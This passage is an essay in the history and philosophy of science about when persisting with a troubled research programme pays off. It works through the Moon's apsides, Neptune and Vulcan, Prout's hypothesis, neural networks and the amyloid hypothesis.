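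In 1694 and 1695 Newton worked with John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, who supplied observations of the Moon. Kollerstrom (1994), in *The Achievement of Newton's Theory of the Moon's Motion*, follows the historian D. T. Whiteside in saying that this work collapsed in the spring of 1695 because the problem was too hard. In 1702 Newton published a short set of rules for calculating the Moon's position. The rules do not mention gravitation, and Kollerstrom found no evidence that Newton had used gravitational calculations to compose them.

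In the second edition of the *Principia*, in 1713, Newton also said he had left the Earth's magnetic attraction out of his calculations because nobody knew how large it was. He thought magnetic force fell off roughly as the cube of the distance, and an added force of that kind would make an orbit turn. Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, observes that Newton could have calculated a magnetic force from the missing half of the motion and declared the problem solved. Newton instead continued to treat the force as unknown.

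Newton's success with a similar calculation must have made the failure more puzzling. The Moon's orbit is tilted relative to the Earth's, and the two points where it crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, called the nodes, also move round the sky. Newton derived their motion from the Sun's pull and came within 2 percent of the observed value.

Few people worked on the problem in the decades after Newton. Mathematicians on the Continent preferred Leibniz's calculus to Newton's geometry, but they had not worked out how to use it systematically with sines and cosines, which are needed to describe repeating motion. Leonhard Euler, a Swiss mathematician, published the first systematic account of how to do this in 1739. Within a few years he and two Frenchmen, Alexis Clairaut and Jean le Rond d'Alembert, were using the new methods to calculate the Moon's motion.

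### Clairaut changes the law

All three got half the observed motion. Wilson notes that they had used rather different methods, so the shortfall did not seem to come from any one method. Jean-Louis Calandrini, a mathematician in Geneva, had earlier described the same gap in his notes to an annotated edition of the *Principia*.

Clairaut wrote to Euler in September 1747 that the result seemed to him the most complete proof that the inverse-square law was insufficient. On 15 November he told the Paris Academy of Sciences the same thing, at a meeting open to the public. He proposed that gravity follows a law with two terms,

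force ∝ 1/r² + a/r⁴

where r is the distance and a is a number that he would choose to supply the missing motion. Historians disagree about the second term. Bodenmann (2010), in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*, gives it as 1/r³. Wilson has the fourth power, as does Beeley (2025), in *Genevan encounters with Newton*, and Murdocke wrote out the formula with a fourth power only a few years after the event, so the fourth power is almost certainly right.

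Clairaut chose a steep power so that the new term would matter between the Earth and the Moon but nearly vanish between the Earth and the Sun. By Newton's formula, the extra force at the Moon's distance must be about 1/240 of the ordinary one to add 1.5 degrees a month. The ratio of the extra force to the ordinary one is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Since the Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, the extra force at the Earth's surface would be 3,600/240, or fifteen, times the ordinary one. Newton had argued that the same inverse-square force makes stones fall and holds the Moon in its orbit. A term this large would make the stones' fall and the Moon's orbit disagree with that law unless the term changed form closer to the Earth.

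Clairaut's contemporaries raised other objections. The naturalist Buffon thought a law with two terms was metaphysically unacceptable, and attacked it at length without contributing to the mathematics. Murdocke objected that a two-term law would give two different distances for the same force. He was mistaken, because when a is positive, as it must be here, only one of the solutions is a real distance. Euler argued more convincingly that the extra term would become too large near the Sun to fit Mercury's observed motion.

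Euler told the Berlin Academy in June 1747 that the inverse-square law needed correction. He thought that gravity came from the pressure of a fluid filling space and would fail at very large distances. D'Alembert kept the law and suggested that a separate force from the Earth, such as magnetism, also acted on the Moon.

People in Geneva came closest to the truth. In December 1747 Amédée de la Rive, a professor there, wrote that the gap between theory and observation probably came from an error in calculation, a slightly inexact assumption or some other unknown cause. He could not believe that a false principle would explain so many complicated phenomena so well. Calandrini also saw no need to change the law. He blamed Newton for treating the Moon's orbit as nearly circular. That diagnosis was wrong, as Clairaut later said rather sharply.

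On 17 May 1749 Clairaut told the Academy that he had been wrong. He had carried his calculation to a second approximation, and the inverse-square law now gave very nearly all of the observed motion. He had already sent the result to London and deposited it in Paris in sealed packets, so that nobody could claim to have corrected him while he finished the work. His paper against Newton's law came off the press at about the same time, which was unlucky, though he described the timing to a friend as extremely fortunate.

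Clairaut would not tell Euler how he had derived the full motion from Newton's theory. Euler then persuaded the Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg to offer a prize for determining whether all the irregularities of the Moon's motion agree with Newton's theory. Euler would be a judge, so he would see Clairaut's entry. It reached him in February 1751, and he spent March checking it. In his own lunar theory of 1753, Euler took the observed motion of the apsides as given, added an unknown correction to the inverse-square law, and calculated that the correction had to be negligible.

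### What the first calculation left out

In modern notation, the turn of the apsides in one month is 360 degrees multiplied by the series

(3/4)m² + (225/32)m³ + (4071/128)m⁴ + ...

where m is the length of the month divided by the length of the year, or about 0.0748. This version leaves out some smaller effects, such as the tilt of the Moon's orbit.

| Terms included | Turn per month | Time for a full circuit |
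|---|---|---|
| m² only | 1.5° | 17.8 years |
| m² and m³ | 2.6° | 10.5 years |
| m², m³ and m⁴ | 2.9° | 9.2 years |
| Observed | 3.0° | 8.8 years |

The terms after m⁴ supply nearly all the rest. According to a modern textbook's *Historical note* on Clairaut, the complete series comes within about 1 percent of the observed period.

The m³ term is 70 percent of the m² term, and the m⁴ term is a third of the m³ term. With m so small, a mathematician would expect each term to be about a thirteenth of the one before it, but the coefficient of m³ is more than nine times as large as that of m².

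The m² term treats the Moon as if it stayed on its undisturbed orbit while the Sun pulled on it. In fact the Sun shifts the Moon off that orbit, which slightly changes the pull. The resulting correction would normally be tiny, but it is large here because one part of the Sun's disturbance rises and falls every 31.8 days, close to the 27.6 days the Moon takes to move from its nearest point to its farthest and back. Weak pushes can send a swing high in the same way if they come almost in time with its motion. For a simple swing, pushes with this ratio of periods have about four times the effect of a steady push of the same strength.

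When two periods nearly match, the algebra involves dividing by a small number. Wilson reports that Clairaut found such small divisors in terms that came from the sideways part of the Sun's pull, which speeds the Moon up or slows it down along its path. Dividing by these small numbers made the terms very large. The enlarged disturbance changes the force that turns the apsides, and adds almost as much to their motion as the Sun's direct effect does.

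The nodes do not have this trouble, so Newton's success with them was misleading. The m² term gives the nodes the same speed as the apsides, but in the opposite direction, so their period is also 17.8 years. The real period of the nodes is 18.6 years, so anyone who judged the first approximation by the nodes would have concluded that it was very good.

Even after Clairaut, the series remained difficult to work with. D'Alembert worked through four successive approximations in 1754 and noted that he could not be sure further ones would keep approaching the observed value. In the nineteenth century Charles Delaunay spent about twenty years on an algebraic theory of the Moon and still had to guess at some of the later terms. George William Hill avoided much of the difficulty in 1877 by starting from an orbit that already included the Sun's main distortion.

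### Kuhn's version of the story

Kuhn told the story briefly in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) as an example of how scientists normally treat an anomaly. In his version, the predicted motion stayed at half the observed one for sixty years while the best mathematicians in Europe struggled with the discrepancy. Some people proposed changes to the inverse-square law, but nobody took them very seriously, and Clairaut eventually showed that astronomers had been right to be patient.

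Kuhn is right that the theory survived and that the fault lay in the calculation. But the most prominent proposal to change the law came from Clairaut, who later solved the problem. He wrote that a theory which could not produce the motion of the apsides was "condemned without appeal". Euler, the leading mathematician of the time, also thought the law needed changing, and still thought so for a while after Clairaut retracted his proposal. When Euler learned of the solution, he told Clairaut that the inverse-square law could be considered solidly established only now. He would hardly have written this if he had assumed all along that the law was true.

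The figure of sixty years is misleading too. Newton had half hidden the discrepancy, so few people could have known about it, and fewer could have done anything about it before 1739. Clairaut sent his first paper on the Moon to the Academy in 1744, and d'Alembert took up astronomy in 1746. Apart from Newton's own attempts, the best mathematicians worked on the problem for about five years before one of them solved it.

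It is hard to say whether Clairaut's doubts helped. He described his solution as an idea he had happened upon, and nothing in his account shows that he would have missed it if he had trusted the law. But his public attack on Newton gave him a strong reason to recheck the calculation, and it gave the mathematicians he had provoked a reason to check it too.

### How discrepancies became evidence

Smith thinks astronomers came to compare their calculations with observations mainly to find out what they had left out. A philosopher might say that Newton's theory failed a test in 1747 and passed it in 1749, but Smith thinks this misdescribes how astronomers came to test the theory.

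Newton's prediction of any orbit assumed that no other forces were at work, and he knew this assumption was false. He expected the real motions to be too complicated for anyone to calculate exactly. His simplified orbits, such as a planet's exact ellipse, therefore describe what would happen in a simpler world, and any difference between a simplified orbit and the real one is information about the real orbit.

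Astronomers then look for the source of the discrepancy. Smith requires this source to be "robust", meaning that it must have effects besides the discrepancy that led astronomers to propose it. Once they confirm some of these other effects, they add the source to the calculation. This usually leaves a smaller discrepancy, and they begin again. On this view, the theory fails only if astronomers cannot find a robust source for a discrepancy. Even if the Earth's magnetism had turned out to cause half the motion of the Moon's apsides, Newton's law would have survived, because it does not imply that gravity is the only force acting on the Moon.

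The evidence for Newton's theory grows stronger each time astronomers trace a discrepancy to a physical source, because they can see a small discrepancy only after correctly subtracting the larger ones. If the law of gravity were just a formula that happened to fit the data, they should soon find a leftover error with no physical source.

Jupiter and Saturn were one of Smith's main examples. Since Kepler's time Jupiter had been speeding up and Saturn slowing down. Euler failed to explain this by their pull on each other in the 1740s, but Pierre-Simon Laplace succeeded in 1785. He found that the planets' positions when they pass each other follow a cycle of nearly 900 years, which shifts Saturn by up to twice the apparent width of the Moon. His explanation relied on the shapes of the two orbits, which astronomers had known for centuries without realizing they had such a large effect, and it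 required no new body.

Astronomers later found that theory gave only half of another effect in the Moon's motion, this time for a different reason. Over the centuries the Moon seems to speed up very slightly, and in 1787 Laplace published an explanation of this from gravitation. In 1853 John Couch Adams showed that Laplace's theory accounted for only about half the effect. This time, adding more terms to the calculation did not supply the rest. Delaunay suggested that the tides might be slowing the Earth's rotation, so that astronomers were timing the Moon with a clock that ran slow. Harold Spencer Jones confirmed in 1939 that the Earth is slowing, and atomic clocks later put this beyond doubt. The explanation is robust in Smith's sense, since a slowing Earth makes the Sun and planets seem to speed up as well.

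Smith's account fits the century after 1749 better than the years before it. Smith himself says that Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert at first treated the inverse-square law as a hypothesis to check against observation. Clairaut's result changed their attitude. In an essay for a 1752 prize, Euler wrote that if calculations about Jupiter and Saturn disagreed with observation, astronomers would always be justified in doubting the calculations before the theory. Astronomers later learned from Mercury that this was not always justified.

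Smith also does not say how long astronomers must look for a source before they should give up the theory, so Feyerabend could again ask why they should not wait a bit longer. The demand for robust sources does limit excuses somewhat. Clairaut's extra term would have done badly by this standard, because he chose the number a to produce the missing motion and could point to no other effect of the term. But when he extended the calculation, he had nothing to adjust, because the lengths of the month and the year fix m. The series could have come to 2 degrees or 5. An old fact can therefore be strong evidence for the inverse-square law, for the reason Zahar gave when he amended Lakatos's standard.

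### What could anyone have known in 1747?

Someone deciding in 1747 whether to keep or change the law did not know about Laplace or Adams, but could base the decision on three things.

Astronomers kept Newton's theory partly because it had succeeded on other problems. Newton had calculated the path of the comet of 1723 to within one minute of arc, a thirtieth of the Moon's width. He had also predicted that the Earth is flattened at the poles, which Clairaut had helped confirm in Lapland ten years earlier. Clairaut and d'Alembert had obtained reasonably good values for the Moon's other irregularities from the same equations that failed for the apsides. De la Rive relied on this kind of evidence. It was good evidence that something like the inverse-square law was true, but weaker evidence that the law was exact at every distance, which was all Clairaut had questioned.

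The theory's record also looked less impressive then than it does now. The return of Halley's comet was twelve years away, and nobody could explain the motions of Jupiter and Saturn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fair-minded admirer of the *Principia* before 1750 would have had to stress its promise more than its achievements.

The theory also had no equal rival. Many people on the Continent still believed Descartes's theory that whirlpools of fluid carry the planets round the Sun, and the Paris Academy had awarded a prize to an essay in that tradition as recently as 1730. But comets cross the supposed whirlpools in every direction without slowing down, and the whirlpool theory offered no comparable calculation of the Moon's path. The closest rival was Clairaut's own law, which kept almost all of Newton's theory, so adopting it would have meant revising the programme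 rather than abandoning it.

Most importantly, the calculation was only approximate, and everyone doing it knew this. There is no simple exact solution for three bodies that attract one another, so Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert had each worked out a first approximation, but none of them had calculated the next one. Wilson says that neither Clairaut nor d'Alembert expected the next one to close so large a gap. Their guess was reasonable, given that m is about 0.075, but they could have checked it with some months of work.

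The three mathematicians were probably misled by their agreement. Because they got the same answer by different methods, they were unlikely to have all made the same arithmetic error. But all three had stopped at the same level of approximation, so their agreement was no evidence that the approximation was good enough. Any set of independent studies that share an untested assumption has the same weakness.

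In 1747 it was sensible to suspect Newton's law but too early to replace it. De la Rive's reply was better than Clairaut's announcement because De la Rive named steps in the reasoning that nobody had yet checked. If Clairaut had calculated the second approximation and found that it added only a tenth of a degree, it would have been much harder to defend the law by saying that the calculation might be inexact, and his proposal to change the law would have been much more attractive.

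### How far the example reaches

The case of the Moon's apsides is a good reason for scientists to finish a calculation before they give up the theory behind it. Clairaut had one specific calculation to finish to learn whether the inverse-square law was wrong. The case gives much less support to someone who asks for patience but cannot say which supporting assumption is doubtful or how to test it.

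The example also doesn't show that sixty years is a reasonable time to wait. If a critic says that a programme has failed for decades, it matters how many of those years its members spent on serious attempts with adequate tools. Five years of hard work by many people with good instruments may be stronger evidence of failure than fifty years in which hardly anyone could try.

Clairaut had removed the strongest objection to the inverse-square law, but his theory still did not predict the Moon's position very accurately. Wilson puts the errors in the lunar theories of Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert at 3 to 5 minutes of arc, not much smaller than those of older rules in Newton's style. In the 1750s, sailors who wanted to find their longitude from the Moon did better with the tables of Tobias Mayer, a German astronomer who combined theory with corrections fitted to large numbers of observations.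 His tables were accurate to between one and two minutes.

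## What do other overdue programmes show about when patience pays?

Clairaut could settle the question of the Moon's apsides by himself, with months of extra calculation. Most people in an overdue programme have a less exact idea of what is missing, and some are waiting for a discovery that nobody in the programme can make.

### An unseen planet, twice

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers then found that several observers had already recorded it as a star, the earliest in 1690. No orbit would fit both the old and the new observations, even with the pull of Jupiter and Saturn included. By the mid-1840s, Smith reports, Uranus was 120 arcseconds from its calculated place, about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width.

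The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier took up the problem in the summer of 1845. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, follows his work through the proceedings of the Paris Academy. Le Verrier first recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn and reworked the old observations. This reduced the discrepancy but left it much larger than the observers' errors. He then rejected a resisting fluid in space, a large moon and a passing comet as possible causes. He called changing the law of gravitation a "last resort". The remaining explanation was an unknown body pulling steadily on Uranus.

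On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier published the planet's orbit, mass and position, and told observers how large it should look in a good telescope. He wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. Galle received the letter on the 23rd and found Neptune that night, less than a degree from where Le Verrier had predicted.

Other parts of the prediction were poor. Le Verrier had written that the planet's average distance from the Sun must be between 35 and 38 times the Earth's, but Neptune's is about 30 times, and its mass is less than half what he predicted. In 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet argued that Galle had found a different planet and that yet another must lie beyond it. Le Verrier replied that he had put Neptune too far away and made it too heavy, and that the two errors nearly cancelled in its pull on Uranus. Smith agrees that the discrepancy could not determine both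 the mass and the distance. The predicted direction was accurate because astronomers had observed Uranus before and after it passed Neptune in 1821.

In 1859 Le Verrier made the same kind of guess about Mercury. He calculated that the other planets should turn the perihelion, the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, by 527 arcseconds a century. Observations of Mercury crossing the Sun's disc showed that it turned 38 arcseconds more than that. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised this excess to 43 in 1882. The excess was about 8 percent of the planets' calculated effect, whereas Clairaut's calculation had left half the motion he was studying unexplained.

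Le Verrier looked for an ordinary cause first. Making Venus a tenth heavier would have supplied the missing motion, but it would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis too quickly. He therefore proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, or a swarm of smaller bodies. That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen something cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier went to his house unannounced, inspected his instruments and took the report seriously. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list of other supposed crossings from 1761 to 1865. Nobody ever confirmed the planet, which Le Verrier called Vulcan.

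Vulcan probably looked like a better guess in 1859 than Neptune had, since Le Verrier had already succeeded with the same method. But it was much harder to test. When Galle looked for Neptune, he knew where to point his telescope and what he should see, so finding nothing would have seriously damaged Le Verrier's theory. Astronomers learned very little from failing to find Vulcan, because it would be close to the Sun's glare, nobody knew its position, and Le Verrier had already allowed for bodies too small to see.

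Astronomers ruled out the alternatives slowly. In 1895 Newcomb rejected many of the proposed sources because they would have disturbed the other inner planets. He rejected a flattened Sun because measurements of its disc showed no such flattening. For his tables he fell back on Asaph Hall's proposal to change the exponent in the law of gravitation from 2 to about 2.00000016. By 1903 Ernest Brown had shown that a change that large was inconsistent with the motion of the Moon's apsides. Einstein calculated the missing 43 arcseconds from general relativity in November 1915, fifty-six years after Le Verrier's announcement. An earlier version of his theory had given only 18.

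Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who thought that no scientist before Einstein could have known that Mercury's discrepancy was important. Other small discrepancies turned out to be mistakes. Newcomb's 1895 list included an unexplained motion in the orbit of Venus, which disappeared when R. L. Duncombe recalculated it in the 1950s. Leftover errors in the orbit of Uranus led some astronomers to search for another planet, but in 1993 Myles Standish showed that these errors vanished once he used a better mass for Neptune and readjusted the orbit. Weinberg's point is a little too strong, though, because Newcomb could see that bad data were a much less likely explanation for Mercury than for Venus. Mercury's excess was more than twenty times its probable error, while Venus's was only three times.

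### Prout's hypothesis

In 1815 William Prout, a London physician, proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. A year later he suggested that all the elements might be made of hydrogen. Carbon, nitrogen and oxygen fitted fairly well, at about 12, 14 and 16, but chemists kept getting a value near 35.5 for chlorine.

Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and poor measurements. This was a reasonable explanation in 1815, and chemists could check it. In 1840 Jean-Baptiste Dumas and Jean Stas corrected the accepted weight of carbon and got almost exactly 12, which encouraged them. Stas then spent years purifying other elements by several methods. He had begun by believing Prout's law, but chlorine stayed near 35.5 however pure he made it, and in 1860 he concluded that the law was an illusion.

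Other chemists saved the law by shrinking the unit. Charles Marignac suggested half the weight of hydrogen, which made chlorine fit, and Dumas later proposed a quarter. But every number lies within an eighth of some multiple of a quarter, so this version could never be far wrong and predicted very little.

Stas had good reason to give up, because he had tested the assumption that Prout's supporters blamed and the discrepancy had stayed the same size. But many atomic weights lay close to whole numbers, and the physicist Robert Strutt calculated in 1901 that the odds against this happening by accident were about a thousand to one. Chemists therefore had evidence of some regularity, even though the law as Prout stated it was false.

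The explanation came from physicists studying radioactivity and electrical discharges in gases. In 1913 Frederick Soddy introduced the name isotopes for atoms of the same element that differ in weight but behave alike chemically. Francis Aston then built an instrument that uses electric and magnetic fields to sort atoms by weight, and in 1920 he reported that ordinary chlorine contains atoms of weight 35 and 37. It has about three of the lighter atoms for each heavier one, so the average weight is about (3 × 35 + 37)/4 = 35.5.

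Both sides had assumed that a chemically pure element consists of identical atoms. Prout's supporters were right to suspect that their samples were mixtures, but ordinary chemical purification could not have separated the components. More careful work of the kind Stas did would therefore never have rescued the hypothesis. Soddy compared the chemists' hard-won figures to the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty.

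The exceptions to Prout's 1815 idea took about a century to explain, and the idea survived only in modified form, so it is debatable whether he was right. Atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, and a nucleus weighs slightly less than its separate parts.

### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Newspapers reported that the US Navy expected such machines to walk, talk and be conscious.

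Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that networks with one layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. The best-known example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose it switches on whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 or 0, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and t is the threshold. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than t as well, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

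A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train several layers at once. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be sterile, and they called this an intuitive judgment that further research should confirm or reject. Their guess was wrong, though their proofs were correct. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that other researchers came to treat their book as a refutation of neural networks in general, which went well beyond what Minsky and Papert had proved.

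In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a method for calculating how changing each weight in a neural network would affect its error. Paul Werbos had described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis. The method dealt with the difficulty of training several layers, but the large successes took another twenty-six years. In the meantime, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s banks were using them to process cheques. On many other tasks a rival method, the support vector machine, did about as well, was easier to train and had a better mathematical theory, so a student in 2000 had good reason to choose it.

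The change came with the ImageNet contest of 2012, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, which they had trained for about six days on two graphics cards. The network's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

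Data and computing power had been the main things missing. Hinton later gave four reasons for the earlier disappointments: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen poor starting weights and the wrong kind of unit. They could have corrected the last two much earlier.

"We need more data and faster computers" can excuse almost any failure, but in the 1990s neural network researchers could at least partly test it. Computers were getting faster at a fairly steady rate, and researchers could train the same network on more examples to see whether its errors kept falling. If the errors had levelled off early, the excuse would have looked much weaker. But nobody could tell how much more data and computing power would be enough, and a supporter who expected ten times the computing power to be enough would have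 been badly disappointed.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Amyloid beta is a protein fragment that forms clumps, called plaques, in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that its build-up starts the disease, leading to nerve cell death and dementia. The best evidence is genetic. People in some families inherit mutations that alter amyloid production, and they develop Alzheimer's unusually early. In 2012 a team studying Icelanders reported a mutation that reduces amyloid production and seems to protect against the disease.

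If the hypothesis is right, removing amyloid early enough should prevent or slow the dementia. Drug companies have tried this since about 2000. Elan stopped giving patients an experimental vaccine in 2002 after some developed brain inflammation. Later autopsies showed that a few vaccinated patients had died with severe dementia even though almost all their plaques had gone. The antibodies bapineuzumab and solanezumab failed in large trials in 2012, and gantenerumab failed in 2022. Drugs that block the production of amyloid also failed, and one, semagacestat, made patients worse.

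Supporters of the hypothesis had three explanations: some of the drugs removed too little amyloid, some patients in the early trials had no plaques, and treatment started too late. The third is plausible because plaques may begin to form up to 22 years before symptoms, according to the Alzheimer's Association (cited in PhillyVoice's *Alzheimer's drugs have no meaningful effect, new analysis says*, 2026).

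Companies acted on the first two explanations. They developed lecanemab and donanemab, which clear most of the plaques, and tested them on patients whose brain scans or spinal fluid showed amyloid. The main trials of lecanemab (van Dyck et al., 2023) and donanemab (Sims et al., 2023) both measured decline on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, on which a higher score is worse.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
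|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length of trial | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Scans showing brain swelling | 13% | 24% |

About 2 percent of patients on placebo had such swelling, which usually caused no symptoms but was occasionally fatal. Assuming patients decline at a steady rate, each drug delayed the disease by about five months over its trial.

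People disagree about whether five months matters to a patient. Andrews and colleagues (2019) estimated that a change must reach one to two points on this scale for a doctor to consider it meaningful. Both drugs fall short of that. Defenders of the drugs reply that the estimate applies to changes in one person, not to differences between the averages of two groups, and that 18 months is a short trial. The trial was too short to show whether lecanemab keeps slowing decline or only delays the disease once. If it kept slowing decline by 27 percent, the difference would reach about 1.2 points after four years. If it only delayed the disease once, patients would never gain more than the five months.

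In April 2026 the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis of 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies, which had 20,342 participants in total. Newsmax's *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit* (2026) reports that the reviewers judged the effects on cognitive decline and dementia "absent or trivial". Eisai, which makes lecanemab, objected that the reviewers had combined drugs that work with drugs that had already failed.

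Eisai's objection is strong if the question is whether lecanemab works. Suppose two of 17 equally large trials found a benefit of 0.5 points and the other 15 found none. The average would be about 0.06 points, which would be almost no guide to how well the two successful drugs work. Pooling is more reasonable as a test of the general claim that removing amyloid helps, but several of the older antibodies removed little of it. Excluding those antibodies does not answer the other criticism of the approved drugs, however. Each gained approval largely on the basis of one large trial, and the benefits in those trials were small.

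Edo Richard, one of the reviewers, told reporters that the results had refuted the idea that removing amyloid helps patients. There is good evidence that removing it after symptoms begin brings no large benefit. This is much weaker evidence against the claim that amyloid starts the disease, because amyloid could set off damage that continues after it is removed. Supporters can test this possibility by treating people who have plaques but no symptoms. Solanezumab failed in such people in 2023, but it did not clear their plaques. If a drug that does clear them fails to delay dementia in these people, supporters will find it hard to keep blaming the failures on late treatment.

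Reports on anti-amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's still conflicted in late 2026. On 20 November, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben* (2026) reported that lecanemab's effect may last for five years. Eight days later, *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drugs Are a Bust* (Simons, 2026) described a study that casts doubt on whether removing amyloid can meaningfully change the long-term course of the disease. The article appeared on Mad in America, a website that campaigns against much of mainstream psychiatry. Long follow-up studies usually have no placebo group, so researchers have to compare the patients with people outside the trial, who may differ from them in other ways.

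The Cochrane reviewers want research to move to other targets. None of those targets has yet produced a drug that clearly slows the disease better than lecanemab or donanemab, and antibodies against tau, the other protein that builds up in Alzheimer's, have so far been disappointing. Older drugs such as donepezil relieve some symptoms for some patients. Many people in the lecanemab and donanemab trials were already taking these older drugs, so the small benefits of the new ones were in addition to any benefit from the old.

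### What people could see while they waited

| Case | Other successes meanwhile | Diagnosis of the delay | Working rival | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus, 1820s–1846 | Many | An unseen planet at a stated place | None | Members of the programme found the planet |
| Mercury, 1859–1915 | Many | Unseen matter, then a slightly different law | None until 1915 | A new theory replaced the old one |
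| Prout, 1815–1920 | Few, but many weights near whole numbers | Impure samples | Chemists could work without the hypothesis | Physicists discovered isotopes |
| Neural networks, 1969–2012 | Some after 1986 | No training method, then too little data and computing power | Yes, in the 1990s and 2000s | Better methods from inside, data and graphics cards largely from outside |
| Amyloid, 1992– | Genetic evidence, drugs that clear plaques | Weak drugs, wrong patients, late treatment | None that clearly slows the disease better | Still open |

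Anyone at the time could have filled in the middle three columns roughly. Those columns would not have distinguished Uranus from Mercury, because Newton's theory had the same successes and no rivals in both cases.

A specific diagnosis was most useful, mainly because people could find out whether it was wrong. Galle confirmed one in a single night. Stas needed years to refute another, but he then had a good reason to stop. When researchers replace one failed diagnosis with another, as astronomers did with Mercury, each new one should count for less unless it comes with a new test.

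A rival that works is a good reason for most people to leave a research programme, but it does not show that the programme will fail. Support vector machines were a better choice than neural networks for many purposes in 2000, but neural networks later overtook them. Funders who gave most of their money to the leading programme and a little to the others would have done well in this case.

Researchers usually can't foresee whether a development outside their programme will rescue it. Nobody in 1860 could have predicted Aston's instrument. Faster computers are an exception, because people could watch computers improve, so waiting for them was more reasonable than waiting for an unspecified discovery.

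The cases also differ in whether it helped that some people kept working on the idea. Krizhevsky's network used a design that LeCun's group had developed in the late 1980s for reading digits, so a small group had most of the method ready when the photographs and graphics cards arrived. Chemists who kept defending Prout after 1860 contributed almost nothing to the discovery of isotopes, so a chemist who gave up on his idea in 1860 could have returned to it in 1920 having lost little. An old idea can therefore turn out to be right without having been worth working on in the meantime.

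Careful work sometimes keeps its value after the explanation it was meant to support fails. Le Verrier never found Vulcan, the planet he proposed to explain the excess precession of Mercury's orbit, but his measurement of that excess, with Newcomb's correction, provided the first successful test of general relativity.

### The programmes nobody remembers

These cases are famous, most of them because they ended well or dramatically, so they make recovery look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 programmes stall and 50 later recover. If historians write about 40 of the recoveries and 20 of the 950 failures, their readers will see a recovery rate of two in three when the true rate is one in twenty. Phlogiston and the ether are well-known failures, but most failed programmes never became important enough for anyone to remember.

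The bias also affects theories of scientific method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lakatos judged such theories partly by whether they made the history of science look largely rational. He thought simple versions of Popper's rule failed this test. But if the history books are full of scientists who persisted and were right, the test will favour theories that recommend too much patience.

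Studies of citations avoid some of this bias because they include papers that nobody remembers. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then many citations. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched more than 22 million papers for them. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real record sagged below the line. Their score is

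B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. For example, a paper with no citations until it receives 20 in the tenth year after the year of publication scores 90. One whose citations rise steadily to 20 scores 0.

The scores form a continuous range, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is less exceptional than earlier researchers had thought. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data was among the highest scorers, and its citations rose sharply around 2002. Many of the new readers of these papers worked in a different discipline, much as with Prout's hypothesis.

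These results do not show how often stalled programmes recover. A paper that nobody ever cites scores 0, the same as one whose citations grew steadily, so the score does not count failures. Some papers that seem forgotten may also attract citations after the study ends. Most importantly, sleeping papers were ignored, whereas people worked on overdue programmes without getting the result they wanted. Perceptrons, for example, were well known throughout the 1970s. A false theory can also be cited often, because citations measure attention rather than truth.

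To measure how often stalled programmes recover, researchers would need a list of them made before the outcomes were known, and would have to follow every programme on it. Drug trials come closest to this, because companies register many of them in advance. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014) counted 244 compounds in Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2012, of which US regulators had approved one. But that is a success rate for compounds, and a single programme can continue after many compounds fail. Researchers had pursued the amyloid hypothesis through more than a decade of failed drugs before lecanemab produced a positive trial.

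## Can a programme that is probably wrong still be worth working on?

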